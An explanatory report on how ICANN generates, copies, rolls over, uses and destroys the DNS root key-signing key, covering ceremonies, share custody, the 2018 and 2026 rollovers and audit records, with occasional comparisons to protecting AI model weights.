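| Validation | FIPS 140-2, level 4 | FIPS 140-3, level 3 (under review in February 2024) |
| Backups of the root key | Encrypted, on smartcards | On dedicated backup HSMs |
| Authorising credentials and encrypting backups | Two separate keys | One domain key for both |
| Officers' credentials at the two sites | Different | Identical |

The arrangements in the last two rows weaken the separation between ICANN's two sites. Before the change, cards from Culpeper would not activate an HSM in El Segundo. Now a thief could combine an HSM from one site with three officers' credentials from the other. ICANN accepted this because each officer's physical key still opens a box at only one site. That limits what an officer can do, but it doesn't help against someone who breaks into the boxes. The identical credentials could help in a disaster because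 staff could carry them from one site to the other.

ICANN also planned to give the recovery key share holders full sets of Luna credentials, including the type that authorises use of the key. Share holders store their bags themselves, so some of these credentials are now outside both safes. Even five share holders acting together would need an HSM or a backup from an equipment safe.

It is less clear whether anyone can copy the credentials later. ICANN states in one passage of its paper that copies can be made at any time, and in another that a duplicate set can be made only when the original is created. If the first is right, a group with access to enough of the originals could make a second set, and finding the credentials intact in their boxes would not prove that no others exist.

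Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced that Verisign would also begin using a Thales HSM for the root's other key, the ZSK, on 1 July 2025, because support for its Keypers was ending too. The root's two keys have separate operators and staff, but they still share an HSM manufacturer, so a serious flaw in Thales's devices could threaten both at once.

### Where a cheaper facility would cut

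A smaller organisation would probably start by merging the outer tiers. IANA requires only four tiers, and lets one barrier serve as several if it is stronger than separate barriers would be. A guarded office building already provides much of what the outermost tiers add, so after merging them a burglar would be delayed somewhat less and the log would have a few fewer entries.

An organisation might next cut the second site, along with its safes, HSMs and staff. This does not make the key easier to steal, but a fire at the remaining site could then stop all work with it. With only one site, the organisation would at least need encrypted backups in another building, especially for a decryption key.

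The dedicated room is also worth keeping, even though each site uses it for only a few days a year. An ordinary meeting room would cost far less, but nobody would know who had been in it the week before, and staff would have to search it for cameras and other devices before every session. The organisation would also have to keep the safes elsewhere, in a place with its own alarm and its own rule against working alone.

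Cutting the monitoring contract would do more harm. Walls and safes only delay an intruder, and the delay is useless if nobody responds to the alarm. Merging the two safes is also a bad way to save money, because it saves only one safe and a couple of controllers per site and lets a single leaked combination expose both the HSMs and the cards.

Numbered bags, a disconnected computer, a published hash and a separate message from the HSM's maker cost little beyond staff time, so a facility on a small budget can keep all four. Its staff have to continue the checks even after several sessions without a mismatch, when they are easy to skip.

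## Generating, copying, replacing and destroying the key

ICANN has created four root KSKs, and IANA publishes what became of each one.

| Key | Generated | Signed the root's key set | Revoked | Removed from the root zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | 16 June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | 11 January 2019 | 22 March 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | 27 October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | Due 11 January 2027 | Due 22 March 2027 |
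| KSK-2023 | 27 April 2023 | Never | – | – |
| KSK-2024 | 26 April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | – | – |

### Two phases at two sites

A new root key starts in a single HSM, and ICANN has to copy it to every other HSM at both sites without exposing it unencrypted. IANA's 2022 procedure, written for the older Keyper devices, does this in two phases, the first at the site where staff generate the key.

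1. Three crypto officers activate the first HSM, and the ceremony administrator uses it to generate the key pair.
2. Staff read the new key's fingerprint, a hash, aloud to the witnesses.
3. Staff copy the public key onto portable media. They also write encrypted backups of the private key, two for each site.
4. They deactivate the first HSM, then activate each of the site's other HSMs in turn and load the key from a backup.
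5. They lock two backups in the equipment safe and prepare the other two for the journey to the second site.

The second phase usually happens during a signing session that the other site would have held anyway. Staff take the backup out of the equipment safe, check that it is genuine, load the key into each HSM and return the backup to the safe. Generating a root key takes at least nine people, the same minimum as a routine signing. The recovery key share holders do not need to attend, because the HSMs already contain the key that encrypts the backups.

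With the newer Luna devices, staff use backup HSMs instead of smartcards, again two for each site.

Loading the other HSMs from a backup also tests the backup. If a smartcard has failed, staff find out while the first HSM still holds the original key, so they can write another card. The test covers only the cards they load, so a fault in a spare card could go unnoticed for years.

The fingerprint lets outsiders check that the key ICANN publishes is the one witnesses saw it generate. If an employee replaced the public key file with her own before it reached ICANN's website, resolvers that installed her key would accept anything she signed. But a witness who had written down the fingerprint could hash the published key and see that it didn't match. IANA's 2025 policy also requires that the methods for validating a published root key prove possession of its private half or of the previous private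 key, which doesn't depend on anyone's notes.

Each key also has a tag, a short number that helps software tell keys apart. KSK-2024's tag is 38696. There are only 65,536 possible tags, so an attacker could keep generating keys until one matched. A careful operator therefore compares the full hash.

### Couriers and the rule against early use

Only staff with an active trusted role may carry the copies to the second site. All the couriers initial each package, and IANA advises them not to travel as a group, presumably so that they can't lose everything in one accident or robbery. When they arrive, they all check the sealed bags.

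If the second site does not yet have the key that encrypts the backups, staff can send it as temporary shares. IANA requires them to divide the shares among several couriers so that no courier can rebuild the key alone. Staff must destroy the shares before the new root key comes into use.

ICANN may not publish a new key as a trust anchor, or add it to the root zone, until every copy is locked in a safe at its destination. If it published the key earlier and a fire then destroyed the first site, resolvers could start trusting a key that nobody could use. The copies also have to be moved before the key enters service, because IANA forbids anyone to take media containing a key in use out of the secure facilities.

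If the chain of custody breaks while a backup of the key is in transit, IANA treats the key as compromised. For example, if a courier's bag goes missing at an airport for an hour and turns up with a torn seal, ICANN may never use the key again, even in the HSMs, which contain the same key. The backup is encrypted, so a thief couldn't use it without the backup-protecting key. But nobody could prove that she hadn't copied the backup, and she could keep the copy for years, waiting for five share holders to become careless or corrupt.

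ICANN can discard the key at this stage by holding another ceremony and accepting a delay of some months, because no resolver depends on it yet. If the same doubt arose after publication, ICANN might have to replace the key on machines all over the internet.

An AI developer could follow the same order, encrypting weights under a new wrapping key only after every backup of the key has arrived and staff have tested it. If something went wrong before then, the developer could discard the key without losing access to any weights.

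### Creating and keeping the seven shares

Staff create the key that protects the backups when they set up the first HSM, before there is a root key to back up. Under the 2022 procedure, the HSM generates this key, splits it into seven shares and exports two complete sets. Staff then use shares to install the key in the site's other HSMs. Each holder receives a sealed bag containing one share from each set. The second share is probably a spare in case a smartcard fails, but it doesn't help a holder who loses the bag.

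The HSMs at the other site also need the key, so at least five share holders have to bring their shares there. The first session requires at least 20 people, including all seven share holders and seven crypto officers, and the second requires at least 18.

Rebuilding the key in a second HSM before the holders leave is a useful rehearsal. After that, IANA checks the shares only through a yearly inventory. A photograph of an intact bag might show that a holder still has the card, but nobody can tell whether the card works without opening the bag.

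If a holder stops responding, staff try every known way to reach her, including any emergency contact she has named. If they recover the bag containing her share, they inspect it in a secure ceremony environment. An intact bag can go to a new holder. If staff lack enough evidence that the bag is intact, they should treat the share as compromised.

How serious a loss is depends on how many shares are missing.

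| Shares lost | Shares left | Can the remaining holders rebuild the key? | Could someone who found all the lost shares rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes, with one to spare | No |
| 2 | 5 | Yes, with none to spare | No |
| 3 | 4 | No | No |
| 4 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 or more | 2 or fewer | No | Yes |

IANA's policy requires recovery procedures for two cases: the permanent loss of two to four shares, and the loss of more than four. It doesn't explain why it separates the cases there, but the table suggests a reason. Once two shares are lost, no spares remain. Once five are lost, the missing shares are enough to rebuild the key, so a loss that was only inconvenient might now mean that someone has stolen the key.

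Oddly, the policy groups the third loss with the second, even though the third leaves the holders unable to rebuild the backup-protecting key. This matters less while an HSM still works, because working HSMs contain both that key and the root key, so ICANN can keep signing while it repairs the arrangement. If every HSM failed before the repair was finished, the backups would be unreadable and ICANN would have to introduce a new root key.

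Under the 2022 procedure, however many shares are missing, ICANN generates a new backup-protecting key, installs it in every HSM at both sites and gives new shares to all seven holders, who must attend in person.

Dividing the old key into new shares would be easier than replacing it, but the old shares would still work. In the earlier example of the three directors, the company could draw a second line that starts at the same height of 5 and give each director a point on it. But any two of the old points would still lead back to 5, so the company has to change the secret itself to stop a thief who has collected two of them.

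ICANN would also need to make new backups under the new key and destroy the old ones, which the old shares could still unlock. If a thief might have copied an old backup as well as collecting five shares, only a new root key would be safe. An AI developer in that position couldn't recover by changing keys, because the thief could still use the old backup-protecting key to unlock the stolen backup of the wrapping key.

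### How a rollover works

Many resolvers can learn a new root key automatically through the RFC 5011 standard. ICANN adds the new public key to the root's key set and signs the set with the old key, which resolvers already trust. A resolver adds the new key to its trust anchors after seeing it there, with valid signatures, for 30 days. The delay makes it harder for a thief with the old key to introduce one of her own, because she would have to deceive resolvers for a month without ICANN noticing.

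After a long standby period, ICANN starts signing with the new key. A few months later it revokes the old key by publishing it with a mark that makes resolvers following RFC 5011 stop trusting it. It then removes the old key from the zone.

The signing calendar sets the dates for replacing the key. Each session produces signatures for one quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. The new key appears, takes over from the old one or displaces it at the start of a slot, which is why many of the dates fall on the 11th of a month. The old key's removal on 22 March falls at the start of the ninth slot.

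ICANN can postpone or reverse each step until it revokes the old key. It needed that freedom the first time.

### A year's delay, then a quiet switch

ICANN planned its first rollover for October 2017. In the months before, some resolvers began sending the root servers a new kind of signal that listed the trust anchors they held. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that these signals came from a fairly small group of machines and were often confusing. Some listed keys that had never belonged to the root, and others seemed to change from one report to the next, which might happen if several resolvers shared an internet address.

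ICANN and Verisign couldn't tell how many of the apparent failures were real, so they postponed the switch for a year. They used the time to study the signals and contact resolver operators who seemed to lack the new key, along with software developers who hadn't added it to their code.

By then ICANN had already generated, copied and published KSK-2017. The delay was caused by a problem in machines that ICANN doesn't run, not by any step inside its facilities. The standby period meant ICANN could easily wait, because the old key continued to sign and the new one remained in the zone as a spare.

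The switch took place on 11 October 2018. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) shows measurements from a network of test devices in which the new key's signature gradually replaced the old one's over the next 48 hours. Resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key set for up to two days, so a badly configured machine could have worked normally for that long before failing. Wessels and Arends attributed the few disruptions to organisations that had not prepared or configured their systems properly, and found no sign that the rollover mechanisms had malfunctioned.

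### The key that ICANN threw away

ICANN planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted its ceremonies, and in-person sessions didn't return to normal until 2022. In March 2023 it announced that it would generate the next key in April. Then Ultra Intelligence & Communications, which made the Keyper HSMs, decided to leave the HSM business. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the Keypers would have no successor, and they had no function for moving a private key to another vendor's device.

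That restriction makes a key harder to steal, but it also meant that ICANN could use a root key only as long as its supply of Keypers lasted. ICANN expected to use the next key from about 2025 to 2029, and hoped to keep its existing devices working for at least five years, until 2028.

ICANN generated the key anyway, two weeks after IANA's announcement. It explained on its mailing list that it might have to retire the new key early or never use it, but that not generating one would leave it with fewer options. ICANN was also buying spare HSMs and looking into reconditioning old ones with new batteries. In July, IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* reported that ICANN had obtained more Keyper HSMs, was talking to other manufacturers and planned to copy the key to the second site that week.

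In February 2024, ICANN (2024) proposed to introduce the Thales Luna through a key rollover. It generated KSK-2024 that April, almost exactly a year after KSK-2023, and abandoned the earlier key. Generating KSK-2023 early was a sensible precaution. ICANN lost some work and a year by dropping it, but no resolver operator had to remove it after a failed launch.

The delay extended the working life of the old key. IANA chose a key length of 2,048 bits expecting each key to serve about five years, but keys have served longer in practice, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes. KSK-2010 signed for a little over eight years and KSK-2017 for exactly eight. Longer use gives an attacker more time to work out or steal a key, though neither appears to have happened.

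An AI developer could face the same problem with a discontinued HSM, but it would be easier to solve as long as the old device still worked, because the developer wouldn't have to wait for strangers to update their machines. The developer could generate a new wrapping key in the new HSM, use the old HSM to decrypt the data key, and encrypt the data key again under the new wrapping key.

### The 2026 switch

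ICANN announced KSK-2024 well before it needed the key. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) gave software vendors the new trust anchor in July 2024, nearly six months before it appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers following RFC 5011 could trust it from 10 February, 30 days later. The 21-month standby period also gave ICANN the option of switching early in an emergency.

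Wessels and Arends compared the two rollovers by counting days from each key's first appearance in the zone. The adoption curves were nearly identical, apart from a temporary dip in the first, and about 500 days after publication over 95% of the resolvers sending signals had the new key. The share of internet users about to lose service could have differed from the remaining 5%, because the figure counts only resolvers that send signals, and one of them might serve a single laptop while another serves millions of people. Some of the reports may also be wrong, as in 2017.

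ICANN made the switch at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS. ICANN's statement four days later, as JPRS relayed it, gave no details of the systems reportedly affected.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German trade report from the days after the switch, reported no known large outages. On the Monday morning, the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare were accepting the root's signatures, though Google was still serving a cached copy signed with the old key. A mailing list where DNS operators discuss outages had received no reports of any by Tuesday morning.

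Domain Brief found two individual complaints. A Zimbra mail administrator wrote that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older with DNSSEC checking turned on could no longer look up signed domains, and that email had been held up since Sunday. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever he turned on checking. Both are unconfirmed forum posts about older or built-in software that apparently lacked the new key. The long standby period helps machines that update themselves, but not a router whose maker has stopped sending updates.

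IANA now aims for a rollover about every three years. It generates each new key after the previous rollover and keeps it on standby for two years. The next rollover will also change the signature algorithm from RSA to ECDSA, which uses much shorter keys and signatures. ICANN intends to generate the ECDSA key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029. Its consultation on the plan drew 12 submissions, which ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) describes as ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

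### Destroying the old key

KSK-2017 no longer signs the root's keys, but resolvers still trust it. Anyone who stole its private half now could use it for forgery until resolvers dropped it. ICANN can't destroy it yet because the key has to sign its own revocation, which IANA has scheduled for publication on 11 January 2027. ICANN can't transfer the key from a Keyper to a Luna, so it needs a working Keyper to make that signature.

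IANA requires ICANN to keep a retired key for 30 days without signing anything with it, then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. Under the policy, this period starts when a new key supersedes the old one. For KSK-2017, that can't sensibly mean the switch in October, because the 30 days would then have ended before the revocation appeared. If the period starts when the key is removed from the root zone on 22 March 2027, it would end on 21 April.

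IANA's rollover calendar lists no date for the destruction. Ceremonies alternate between the sites, and if the 2027 calendar is similar to 2026's, El Segundo might not destroy its copies until August.

The session takes at least nine people, including three crypto officers. They follow these steps under the 2022 procedure.

1. The officers activate the HSM.
2. Staff delete the old key and check that the HSM no longer contains it.
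3. If the backups also contain a key still in use, staff write new ones with only the current keys.
4. They destroy every backup that contains the old key.
5. They deactivate the HSM.

The check in step 2 is good evidence about that HSM, provided its software reports correctly, but it can't rule out a copy elsewhere. With two HSMs and two backups at each site, ICANN has at least eight copies to account for, and witnesses must rely on records for any they don't see destroyed. A courier's lapse in 2016 would therefore still matter in 2027. IANA forbids archiving the private key because an archived copy would be one more to guard.

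The same duty applies if ICANN hands the work to another organisation. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025), the outgoing operator must destroy its private key once ICANN has confirmed that the successor's systems work.

A key still needs to be destroyed after it is revoked. Wessels and Arends found that in July 2026, seven years after ICANN revoked KSK-2010, about 3.5% of the resolvers that reported their trust anchors still listed it. If those reports are accurate and somebody had kept a copy of the private key, these resolvers might still accept forgeries signed with it.

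Before destroying an old wrapping key, an AI developer would also have to find each backup it still needs, encrypt that backup's data key under the new wrapping key and check that the backup opens. Any backup whose data key is encrypted only under the old wrapping key becomes unreadable when staff destroy that key.

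## Running a scripted signing session

ICANN uses the root key far more often than it replaces it, usually in a one-afternoon session. Root KSK Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo on 12 August 2026. IANA planned to sign Verisign's working keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old HSMs, 5W and 6W. Foley (2026), who manages IANA's cryptographic keys, had announced the date on 31 March and kept the following day in reserve. This session mattered more than most because it would produce the signatures needed to switch to KSK-2024 on 11 October.

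### What a script looks like

A ceremony script is a numbered list of small actions, with space beside each one for initials and a time. The internal witness fills in a copy as the group works, and that copy becomes the annotated script.

Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs DNS services, holds its own DNSSEC ceremonies, and its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) divides the work into small steps. In step 10, the safe controller opens the safe and makes an entry in its log sheet. In step 11, the controller takes out the HSM, the start-up disc and the laptop, records their bag or serial numbers, and puts them on a surface in everyone's view. In step 12, the ceremony administrator reads out the HSM's numbers. The 2017 *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* also has the group switch to a common UTC clock early on, so that the times on paper match those in the computer logs.

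A script lets even a crypto officer who has never configured an HSM notice when the ceremony administrator types a command that isn't on the page. It also moves most decisions to the weeks before the session, when people have time to argue about them. According to ICANN's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes*, staff sent participants a script before the April 2017 ceremony with the changes marked in yellow, some of them based on participants' suggestions. ICANN had also tested its revised signing software with Verisign and had an outside firm review it.

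ICANN's ceremony scripts have grown since its seventh ceremony, in 2011, when the script ran to 23 pages. Ondřej Filip, a crypto officer at Culpeper, puts the May 2022 script at 54 pages, which took 14 people six hours. The April 2023 script ran to 44 pages and took 19 people three and a half hours, although they also generated a root key. More steps give a witness more chances to catch a mistake, but few people can watch closely for six hours.

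### From check-in to the last safe

Ceremony 62 was scheduled to start at 1 p.m. According to the times in IANA's log file names, the log of the HSM's messages began at 2:12 p.m., and the signing program ran four times, first at 3:01 p.m. and last at 3:17 p.m. The group therefore took about two hours to get ready to use the key and roughly a quarter of an hour to use it.

Wessels, in CircleID, describes the signing session of August 2022 at the same site. Its main stages were these.

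1. Staff take the HSM, the laptop and its start-up media out of the safes, and the crypto officers' credentials out of the deposit boxes.
2. They start the laptop from the read-only media, which was a DVD in 2022. ICANN changed to SD cards in April 2023, according to Filip.
3. They connect the HSM to the laptop with two cables, one for data and one that carries the HSM's messages into a log.
4. The officers' credentials activate the HSM.
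5. Staff plug in a USB drive containing Verisign's request and start the signing program.
6. Verisign's representative confirms the request, and the ceremony administrator tells the program to sign.
7. The program saves the signed response on a USB drive, which goes to the IANA team that plans the ceremonies.

Staff then shut everything down, seal it in numbered bags and lock both safes. At the end of the seventh ceremony, participants signed the internal witness's copy of the script and wrote their names, citizenship and the time on it.

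Ceremony 62 needed more equipment than the 2022 session because the rollover required signatures from both KSK-2017, which exists only in Keyper HSMs, and KSK-2024, which exists only in Luna HSMs.

### Verisign's request and the spoken check

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign produces a key signing request, a file listing the public keys that the root zone will publish in the coming quarter. It sends the file securely to IANA, which stores it until the ceremony, when IANA's operations team brings it into the room.

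IANA's *KSK Software Maintenance Procedure v3.7* describes the program that reads this file. The program checks that Verisign holds the private half of each ZSK and that the request follows on from the previous response. An attacker who substituted her own ZSK would have to get past both checks. The program then has the HSM sign each set of keys in the request and writes out a signed key response.

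The people in the room also check that the request matches Verisign's copy. The program computes a hash of the request and displays it as 32 words. A Verisign representative, who has first shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words Verisign computed from its copy, and the crypto officers and other participants compare them with the screen. For the last quarter of 2022, the words began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Two-syllable and three-syllable words alternate, so a listener can notice if the reader skips one.

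If anyone alters the request, each word of the new hash has only a one in 256 chance of matching the old one, so the listeners would almost certainly hear wrong words from the start.

IANA's *KSK Software Maintenance Procedure v3.4* (2022) requires the program to stop if its operator does not confirm the hash, for example because the words don't match. The program must also display a hash of the finished response, so that people can later check that Verisign received the same file that left the room.

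The file and the words arrive by separate routes, as a new HSM and its serial number do. An attacker who altered the request on IANA's systems would also have to alter the representative's copy of the words to avoid detection. But if an attacker inside Verisign changed the request before anyone computed the hash, the words would match and the HSM would sign the attacker's key. An AI developer could use the same check on anything that one team prepares and another approves at a ceremony, such as the software allowed to receive a decryption key.

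### Nine slots and 21-day signatures

ICANN signs a quarter's keys in advance. The HSM makes a separate signature for each of the quarter's nine slots, and each signature is valid for 21 days. The last quarter of 2022 followed this schedule. The last quarter of 2026 also has 92 days, and the KSK switch on 11 October 2026 fell at the start of that quarter's second slot.

| Slot | Signature valid from | Signature expires | ZSKs in the key set |
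|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 October | 22 October | Previous quarter's and current |
| 2 | 11 October | 1 November | Current |
| 3 | 21 October | 11 November | Current |
| 4 | 31 October | 21 November | Current |
| 5 | 10 November | 1 December | Current |
| 6 | 20 November | 11 December | Current |
| 7 | 30 November | 21 December | Current |
| 8 | 10 December | 31 December | Current |
| 9 | 20 December | 10 January | Current and next quarter's |

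The first and ninth slots contain two ZSKs because resolvers can store the key set for up to two days. If Verisign started signing with a new ZSK that it had just published, some resolvers wouldn't have it yet and would reject genuine answers. So the new key appears in the ninth slot, before it is needed, and the old one stays in the next quarter's first slot while resolvers may still be storing answers signed with it.

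If a fault had stopped Verisign from publishing the second slot's signature on 11 October 2026, the first slot's signature would still have been valid for 11 days. Verisign could even have skipped the second slot, because the third begins on 21 October, a day before the first signature expires. Skipping it would have delayed the rollover by ten days without breaking any lookups.

The end of the quarter has less slack. The eighth signature expires at 00:00 on 31 December, and the next quarter's first signature begins a day later. If Verisign missed the entire ninth slot, the root's key set would have no valid signature for that day, and the new ZSK would appear without warning. The same gap could occur at the end of September, because the third quarter also has 92 days.

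The overlap protects against trouble in publishing an existing signature, but not against ICANN failing to make one. On this calendar, the last signature for the third quarter of 2026 expired on 10 October, 59 days after Ceremony 62. ICANN would have had about eight weeks to recover if both the session and its reserve date had failed.

Signatures that stayed valid longer would give more slack, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen ZSK. Signing in advance adds a related risk, because someone who stole the ZSK in October and also had the quarter's signed response could keep using the key until 10 January, even if Verisign replaced it at once. ICANN and Verisign therefore have a good reason not to circulate a response before its slots begin.

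### Four responses for one quarter

An ordinary quarter needs one signed response, but Ceremony 62 ran the signing program four times because nobody knew in August whether the October switch to the new key would work. A crypto officer wrote for LACNIC in 2025 that during a rollover the group has to prepare for different scenarios, including an emergency withdrawal of the new key.

IANA labels the stages of a rollover with letters. Judging from the calendar, only the old KSK is in the root's key set at stage C, the new KSK is added on standby at stage D, and the new KSK does the signing at stage E. If so, the four runs prepared for the following situations.

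| Time of run (UTC) | IANA's label | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 22:01 | Forward, D to E | The switch goes ahead, and KSK-2024 signs from 11 October |
| 22:07 | Back-out, E to D | The switch goes wrong, and KSK-2017 takes over again |
| 22:12 | Extend, D to D | ICANN postpones the switch, and KSK-2017 signs all quarter |
| 22:17 | Back-out, C to C | ICANN has already withdrawn KSK-2024, and KSK-2017 continues alone |

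The last run covered the possibility that ICANN would withdraw KSK-2024 from the zone before October. At the February and April sessions, ICANN had prepared responses for doing this. If it had used one during the summer, the root would have entered October without the new key, and the other three responses would have started from the wrong set of keys.

Suppose large internet providers had reported on 12 October that their customers could no longer look up names. Without the back-out response, ICANN would have had to bring three crypto officers and the staff who open the rooms and safes to a facility before it could make new signatures with KSK-2017. For a few days Verisign could have gone back to the first slot's signature, made with KSK-2017, but that expired on 22 October. With the back-out response already signed, ICANN and Verisign would have needed only to agree to use it. Resolvers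 would have picked up the old key's signature as their stored copies expired, within about two days.

Each extra response took only four to six minutes, because the HSM was already active and everyone was in the room. But the extra responses create a new risk, since loading the wrong file could reverse a working rollover. Verisign runs automatic and manual checks before it imports a response, and those checks matter more when several valid files exist for the same quarter.

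An AI developer can't prepare for a failure in quite this way. A signed response contains only public keys and signatures, so ICANN can store a spare without exposing the KSK. The equivalent for a weights file would be a data key decrypted in advance, which is the secret the ceremony exists to protect. The developer could instead encrypt the same data key under both its old and new wrapping keys, and keep the copy encrypted under the old key until the new arrangement has proved reliable.

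### Departing from the script

An exception is a step that departs from the script. The ceremony administrator decides on each exception after consulting the internal witness, who records it. Packet Clearing House records exceptions on separate sheets, and Filip reports that the minutes of ICANN's sessions cover every small detail, including exceptions.

Suppose the bag number in the script differs from the number on the bag by two swapped digits. The ceremony administrator reads out the number on the bag, and an officer points out the mismatch. The witness then checks the log entry from the session when staff sealed the bag. If the log matches the bag, the script has a typing error, and the group can record an exception and carry on. If the log doesn't match the bag either, somebody may have replaced the bag, and a note in the margin would not resolve the discrepancy.

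After some failures, nobody present may choose to continue. ICANN's 2011 script required the group to end the ceremony if the hash of the start-up disc was wrong, and the signing program must terminate if its operator rejects the request's hash. These rules protect an honest ceremony administrator from pressure to finish when a dozen people have travelled to attend, and they make it harder for a dishonest one to pass off an attack as a technical fault.

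ICANN tries to script foreseeable departures from the usual session. *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, a guide for people planning to attend, lists tasks that lengthen a session, such as replacing an HSM, changing a crypto officer or creating a new key. Staff add these to the script and agenda when they know in advance. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA scheduled a single session to produce signatures for three calendar quarters instead of the usual one quarter. This was a large change, but the group had a script for it.

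Other faults prevent a session from starting and cannot be handled by recording an exception. In February 2020, a faulty safe lock made ICANN postpone its fortieth ceremony by several days. IANA lists the ceremony under 16 February.

Frequent exceptions are risky even when each is harmless, because people who have watched the ceremony administrator work around a small problem at every session may be slower to object to a workaround that matters. ICANN can reduce this risk by correcting the next script after each exception, as it did in response to participants' comments in 2017.

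### Destroying HSMs 5W and 6W

ICANN introduced HSM 5W in August 2019 and HSM 6W in February 2022. Both were Keypers, and their internal batteries cannot be replaced on site. Erasing the keys alone would have left devices that a thief with a laboratory might search for traces of the keys.

ICANN erased its first devices, HSMs 1 and 2, at El Segundo in August 2016, tested destruction on HSM 1 in February 2018, and destroyed both in August 2019, three years after erasing them. IANA published a certificate that the critical components of HSMs 5W and 6W had been destroyed, presumably those that store and use keys.

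Staff were due to destroy HSMs 5E and 6E in the same way at Culpeper in April 2026. The file names of the destruction certificates in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) are dated 1 May, the day after the session. Staff may have filed the paperwork a day late, but if they did part of the destruction on 1 May, witnesses who had gone home would have to rely on the certificates for that part.

ICANN could not destroy every Keyper at El Segundo in August because it still needed KSK-2017. It kept 7W, which it used that afternoon, and 8W, which it had used in February. ICANN's 2024 plan is to destroy the last Keypers there and the remaining copies of KSK-2017 in the third quarter of 2027.

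### The November session

The next ceremony was in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, a month after the switch. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the group signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027, again with four runs of the program. By then ICANN knew that KSK-2024 was working, so the scenarios covered the next stage of the rollover.

The main response moves from stage E to stage F, when ICANN is due to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January. KSK-2017 has therefore already signed the notice of its own revocation, two months before Verisign is due to publish it. Two other responses would leave the keys as they are, with either KSK-2024 or KSK-2017 signing.

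The back-out is different this time because ICANN cannot reverse a revocation by going back from F to E. If publishing the revocation causes trouble, ICANN can instead remove the old key early. IANA labels this back-out "F to G", and G is probably the stage at which the revoked key has left the zone.

| 2026 ceremony | Site | Start to first signing run | Signing runs | Other scheduled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
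| 60, 11 February | El Segundo | 2 h 6 min | 3 | Introduce a backup HSM |
| 61, 30 April | Culpeper | 1 h 44 min | 3 | Destroy two HSMs |
| 62, 12 August | El Segundo | 2 h 1 min | 4 | Destroy two HSMs |
| 63, 12 November | Culpeper | 1 h 25 min | 4 | None listed |

The times are measured from the advertised start, so a late start would explain some of the differences. The November group had the shortest wait, and its agenda listed only signing.

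ICANN ran a separate acceptance test for new HSMs, with its own script. It also published version 3.0.0 of its offline operating system alongside version 2.0.1, which it had used all year. Both steps probably help prepare for the sessions IANA has scheduled for 29 and 30 April 2027. IANA is due to delete KSK-2017 on the first day, then introduce six new HSMs and generate KSK-2027 on the second.

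## Recording, auditing and publishing the session

People who can't attend a ceremony can watch it live and later go through the files ICANN posts online. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) dates the live broadcasts to 2018. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), each ceremony is a public event with room for a few outside observers, and anyone planning to watch should read the draft script first. Foley (2026) announced the files from the February 2026 session eight days after it took place.

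### The files from Ceremony 62

IANA lists 14 files for the August 2026 session, totalling about 12 gigabytes, nearly all of it video. An archived copy of the live broadcast is separate from these.

| File | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Proposed script | What staff planned to do |
| Annotated script | What the group did, when, and where it departed from the plan |
| Recordings from three cameras | Whether the annotated script matches what happened in the room |
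| Four signing logs, one per run | How the program checked Verisign's request, and which rollover scenario each run was for |
| Signing computer's audit log | What ran on the laptop |
| Audit log of HSM 7W | Which messages the older Keyper HSM put out while it was switched on |
| Operating system image and its hash | Which software the laptop was supposed to run |
| Photograph of a destruction certificate | Who vouched for the destruction of HSMs 5W and 6W |

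The annotated script is the most useful of these because it gives the time of every step, so a reader curious about an exception can find that moment in the recordings and logs.

The list has no separate log for the Luna HSM, which holds KSK-2024, so anyone studying what that device did probably has to rely on the laptop's log and the video. The list also omits the signed responses, because ICANN keeps signatures confidential until the root zone needs them.

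ICANN also publishes records of minor work. The files in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* include an annotated script and camera footage from a separate session to maintain one of the safes.

### The record ICANN keeps to itself

ICANN keeps a fuller record privately. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025), the ceremony administrator assembles an audit bundle after each session. It contains the recordings, the signed script, the internal witness's attestation, the signing logs, and the door and alarm system's logs since the previous bundle. The administrator and at least one person in a different trusted role review the bundle and check the handwritten signatures and the seals on the bags. They then seal the originals and a set of copies in tamper-evident bags, which go to separate secure locations. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy*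 (2025) requires ICANN to keep these records for at least ten years.

The door logs would be the most useful record for a sceptic, because they would show any visit between sessions, but they are not among the files for Ceremony 62. IANA's policy forbids staff to show system logs to anyone outside the team unless the operations security staff approve an exception in advance. ICANN evidently makes an exception for the signing logs, since they are online. The public record therefore covers about four afternoons a year and a few maintenance visits, so it would not show what a dishonest employee did on other days.

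### The annual audit

Outside accountants can look at records that the public can't. Every year an accounting firm examines the root KSK system and issues a System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) report, which is meant for general readers. IANA's *Audit Programs* lists 16 of these reports for the root KSK, the first covering the second half of 2010 and the newest covering the year to 30 November 2025. The auditor considers whether the system was protected against unauthorised access, whether it was available when ICANN needed it, and whether its processing was complete, accurate, timely and authorised.

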